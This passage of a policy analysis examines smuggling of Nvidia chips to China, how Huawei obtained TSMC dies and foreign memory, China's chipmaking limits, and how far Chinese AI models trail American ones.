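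In early 2026 Reuters reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, may have trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US had not allowed into China. Chen cited the report as evidence that smuggling continued for chips more powerful than the H200. The Reuters report is a serious lead but not proof, because it relied on one anonymous senior official in the Trump administration.

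Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that smuggled restricted Nvidia chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 750,000 to 1 million chips. The Hao Global, Super Micro and California cases together involve at most about 130,000, including chips that agents seized. So if the estimate is even roughly right, these prosecutions cover less than a fifth of the trade. That wouldn't be surprising, since smugglers try to hide their business, but it also means that the court cases can't confirm the estimate. The conversion from power to chips is also uncertain.

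On that estimate, China has obtained enough chips for several very large clusters, though the chips are probably spread among many owners. Smuggling on that scale would seriously weaken the controls, but they would still have some effect because buyers must find each batch through intermediaries, risk losing it and run the chips without the manufacturer's help.

### Nvidia's answers

Nvidia used to dismiss reports of chip smuggling, calling some "tall tales" and saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls.

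By the time Chen asked about Hao Global, Nvidia was arguing mainly that smuggling was impractical. A spokesperson said assembling data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because data centres are complex and Nvidia won't support or repair restricted products. Two months later Nvidia repeated the argument in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), and added that its own checks had helped bring would-be smugglers to court.

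Without support, smuggled chips must be less reliable and more expensive to run. But buyers have kept paying for them, and in the Super Micro case they allegedly received complete servers rather than loose parts. Nvidia's argument seems weak for the eight-chip boards in the Hao Global case, though it may become stronger as Nvidia's systems get larger and harder to install without help.

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also stressed that the supply chain is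 complicated and that Nvidia sells to companies that build the computers (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

In the two cases Chen investigated, the smugglers bought from Lenovo and Super Micro, not from Nvidia. Grunewald told Chen that if a server builder fails to check its customers, Nvidia could do everything right and still see its chips diverted. But Senator Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify chip sales to China, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Lawmakers also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose chips they suspect may have gone to China.

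### Whether enforcement can keep up

Company checks stop some orders. In a case Gerut describes, prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 and send them to China through fake buyers in Thailand. One supplier's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. The three had allegedly forged their end-user certificates, much as Hsu lied to Lenovo, so the supplier that blocked them may have checked more closely than Lenovo did.

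When those checks fail, the government often acts too late to stop the shipments. Prosecutors say $510 million of Super Micro servers went to China in spring 2025, months before the company's August audit and almost a year before the charges. Punishing the people responsible may deter others, but it doesn't recover the servers. Agents did intercept chips in the Hao Global case, and the New Jersey seizure depended on a tip. Grunewald wants BIS to pay people who report violations, as a bipartisan bill in Congress would allow, possibly with a share of the penalty.

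Fines have mostly been over other technology. In the 12 months to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers of chip technology to China, according to Gerut. Most of that seems to come from settlements with Applied Materials ($252 million, over chipmaking equipment) and Cadence ($95 million, over chip-design technology). Congress has since given the bureau, which had lost many of its specialists, another $44 million for enforcement. The administration has asked for enough money for 2027 to double the workforce.

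More inspectors would help, but the dummy servers show that counting boxes in a warehouse can miss chips that have been moved. The chip-tracking bill that Chen covered in May 2025 addresses that weakness more directly. If a processor could reliably report its location, a false label would not be enough to hide that it had moved.

Heim told The Wire China that the ideal amount of smuggling is zero but that reaching zero wouldn't be worth it. Legal sales could reduce demand for smuggled H200s, as Chen suggested, but they would also give China more compute and wouldn't reduce demand for the Blackwell chips that remain banned. Not every Chinese developer needs to smuggle chips. Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports that some were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, a route the November 2026 rules now restrict.

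## Whether a shortage of chips limits Chinese AI

Smuggling would matter less if China could make enough good AI chips itself. Its leading AI chips are Huawei's Ascend processors. In October 2024, Chen wrote about evidence that TSMC had made part of at least some of them, although TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020 because of US rules.

### How TSMC's silicon reached Huawei

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and told TSMC. The die reportedly matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to eeNews Europe's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain related AI developer after Huawei find*. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo. A contract chipmaker works from its customer's design and may never see the finished product. An unnamed industry insider quoted by TrendForce said Huawei had proxy companies order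 silicon from TSMC, then brought it to China to cut up and package. If so, TSMC's order books would have shown only the proxy.

In *TSMC's Huawei Headache*, Chen asked why TSMC was supplying Sophgo. TSMC has only about 500 customers, he noted in The Wire China, so it could have looked closely at each one. He reviewed Sophgo's ownership records and found ties to the Chinese state and the cryptocurrency business. Bitmain, which makes Bitcoin-mining machines, spun off Sophgo around 2020. Bitmain's co-founder Micree Zhan still indirectly owned about 22 percent of Sophgo, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain, Co-Founder Deny Involvement in Reported US Probe on Huawei* (2024). These ties gave TSMC reasons to ask questions, though they don't prove that Sophgo was buying for Huawei.

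Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and had sent TSMC a detailed report to show this. Bitmain and Zhan also denied involvement. The Biden administration still added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, as South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) reported. Adding a company to the list is an administrative decision and doesn't require a court to find wrongdoing.

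Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, uses two dies, so that would be enough for a million of them. In October 2025 TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and again found TSMC dies, along with older high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)).

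Huawei's early output is therefore a poor guide to what China can make alone. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, and had enough memory for another 430,000 in 2026. Together, those chips need about 2.1 million dies, roughly the number that the officials CSIS cited said TSMC had supplied. In principle, Huawei could have built nearly all of them without any dies from SMIC.

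White House officials reportedly considered Huawei's progress when they decided to allow H200 sales. They had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). But CloudMatrix needs 384 chips to do that, while the NVL72 has 72. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, objected that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to come from Taiwan and South Korea, not China.

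### Stockpiles

Other Chinese companies also bought chips before the rules took effect. In January 2025 Chen posted that China had imported more chips than oil in 2024, which he called "a remarkable stat." According to the newspaper article he linked to, many firms had stockpiled chips before new US sanctions. The comparison covers every kind of chip, including those in phones and cars, so it doesn't show how many AI chips China stored.

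Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, just before US limits took effect. A 910C needs eight of those stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips, before any losses in assembly. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Stockpiling of chipmaking equipment is harder to distinguish from ordinary expansion. In February 2025, Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, expected China's share of its revenue to fall by about five percentage points in one quarter, according to Fortune (2025). This may have been because Chinese factories had bought early or because the new rules blocked sales. Unlike stockpiled memory, a stockpiled machine can make chips for years, though it needs spare parts and servicing.

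### What limits Chinese factories

In *Grading Day* (April 2025), Chen wrote that China had spent $142 billion on its chip industry since 2014 but still struggled to make chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below. (A smaller number means a newer process that packs transistors more densely.) He thought US controls on equipment made it unlikely that China would catch up soon. China was doing better with older chips, and he cited an American industry forecast that it would make 37 percent of the world's chips at 28 nanometres and above by 2032. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Made in China 2025* (2025) also found that China still depended heavily on foreign companies for cutting-edge chips.

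SMIC has since moved further below 10 nanometres, but with older machines. The densest chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China can't buy. Without them, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, and each pass takes time and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI puts the transistor density of SMIC's best mass-produced process at about half that of the TSMC process Nvidia will use for its new Rubin chips.

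Errors reduce the yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of small phone dies (137 square millimetres) work, but only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. This probably explains why Huawei reduced the dies in its Ascend 950 to about 400 square millimetres each, from about 665 in the 910C. At the example's defect rate, that change would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 percent. These figures are illustrative and are not SMIC's actual yields.

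For now, the supply of memory is a tighter limit than the supply of dies. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, began 2026 making very little high-bandwidth memory. Fedasiuk and Torres may be right that China can print millions of high-end dies in 2026, but Chinese companies could still lack the memory to turn them all into good AI chips.

Chinese equipment makers are growing, and the controls have helped them. CSET expects companies such as Naura and AMEC to build on the market share they gained over the previous five years and to spend some of the new revenue on more advanced tools. An essay in American Affairs argues that Chinese factories would otherwise have avoided inferior domestic machines, and that the October 2022 controls "added rocket fuel" to the toolmakers' efforts. But growth in other equipment doesn't replace the missing lithography machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to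 have advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030.

Huawei plans to get around the problem by stacking one layer of circuits on another, first in its phones and then, in 2030, in its Ascend chips. US controls don't cover much of the equipment for joining the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

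### How many chips Huawei makes

Berman and Chen reported in The Wire China that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) attributes the figure to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and says it referred to Huawei's Ascend chips. Kessler also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly. Two months later David Sacks criticised the Biden rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export.

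Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 800,000 Ascend chips, four times the official figure. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI includes chips built from TSMC dies and foreign memory, while the officials may have meant only what China could make itself. For 2026 Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million:

| Ascend model | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that China can make | 750,000 |
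| 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory. The half with slower memory are suited to reading a user's prompt, which a chip can process all at once. They are worse at generating the answer, because they must fetch the model's numbers from memory again for each word or part of a word. The estimates for smuggled memory are especially uncertain, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

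The number of chips also overstates Huawei's position. Its best chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips have as much computing power as about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 have as much as about 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. In practice the gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

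These estimates support Lutnick's conclusion more than they support his number. Huawei can export chips, as Sacks suggested. But Chinese developers still want Nvidia hardware, so large exports would probably worsen the shortage in China.

Epoch AI expects more Chinese memory to close only part of Huawei's gap with Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei can get from chips that use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times.

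Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies have other domestic chips, rented computers abroad and Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled. If the estimate by Nanos and colleagues is roughly right, the smuggled chips alone may provide about as much compute as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

### How far behind the models are

Chen's December 2024 article reported that experts considered the leading Chinese models as good as American ones. When he posted the article, he wrote that some experts thought the Chinese models could be better within a year. Semafor repeated Chinese advantages reported by The Wire China, of which only the stockpile of chips was bound to shrink. Semafor also quoted the Wall Street Journal's prediction that the gap would widen as the chip limits took effect.

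Two years later, Chinese models are close but behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares proprietary models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. For each open model, Raschka finds the date when a public proprietary model first reached the same score on a combined index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

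Other measurements give larger gaps:

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The two Epoch AI results come from *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Both cybersecurity comparisons used Chinese models.

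The measured gap also depends on the test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, even without meaning to, so private tests may measure general ability better.

All these comparisons leave out models that American companies haven't released, and Raschka notes that those companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The experts in Chen's article were therefore right that Chinese developers were keeping close, but these measurements show no sign that they overtook the leaders.

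### Why a small gap in models can coexist with a large gap in compute

A company with less compute can use it more efficiently. Moonshot attributes the performance of Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, to new designs. One is a "mixture of experts", in which only a few parts of the model work on each word. Another uses linear attention in place of some ordinary attention, the step in which a model compares each word with the others in a text. The number of comparisons in ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes a hundred times as many. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

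Developers can also learn from stronger models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This can save much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission, and Moonshot denies that K3 was a distilled copy. A Chinese column by 佘 (2026), *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, asks whether the newer model restored the country's standing. 佘 argues that Moonshot's progress after American companies strengthened their defences disproves the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. That progress is evidence against the most extreme version of the accusation, but Moonshot could still have benefited from answers that someone collected earlier, or from defences that didn't work.

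Foreign data centres are a third source of help. The chip bans didn't stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, as Tech Policy Press' *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* explains, but the rules of November 2026 now limit this.

Finally, training one strong model takes much less compute than serving a very large number of users. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one), while answering users takes about two. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore use as much compute serving users as it did in training once it had processed 90 trillion tokens for them. At a trillion tokens a day, that would take three months, and the compute used for serving would keep growing.

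Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough compute, Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that releasing a model's weights lets a company use computing capacity that others have paid for. A model can therefore spread widely even if its developer can't serve everyone who wants it. Chan said export restrictions don't fully explain why Chinese developers release their models, but limited compute makes doing so more attractive.

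Research also needs compute. In January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that Chinese AI lacked the resources to rival the American leaders, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). Egypt Independent quoted Alibaba's Lin as saying that American companies were putting "massive compute" into next-generation research while Chinese ones were "relatively stretched thin". Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win more state support or looser controls, but that motive makes it harder to explain why Moonshot turned away paying customers.

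### Failed controls or delayed ones

People who think the controls failed can point out that four years after the October 2022 rule, the best Chinese model is only about three months behind the best public American one. The gap at release was 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. The controls also gave Chinese factories a reason to buy from Naura and AMEC, and Chinese developers a reason to improve Huawei's software.

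The other reading is that the controls work with a delay. Chinese companies bought Nvidia's A800 and H800 legally until late 2023, and the limits on memory came more than a year later. Huawei then used its stocks of foreign dies and memory. On this view, the models of 2024 to 2026 show what Chinese developers can do while those supplies last, and 2027 will be the first real test of how Huawei does without them.

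The evidence on chip production favours the second reading, since Huawei would make far fewer chips with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It is less clear whether a chip shortage will hold back Chinese models. The Journal predicted a wider gap in December 2024, but on Raschka's measure the newest Chinese flagship was closer to the leading models than R1 had been. Epoch AI's average gap, however, grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. If progress speeds up, the same gap in months can also mean a larger difference in ability. Epoch AI compares its four-month gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

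If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027 as the stockpiles run out, the case for a delayed effect will be much stronger. If they stay about three months behind, supporters of that case will have to show that smuggling, rented computers or new H200 sales made up for the missing chips.
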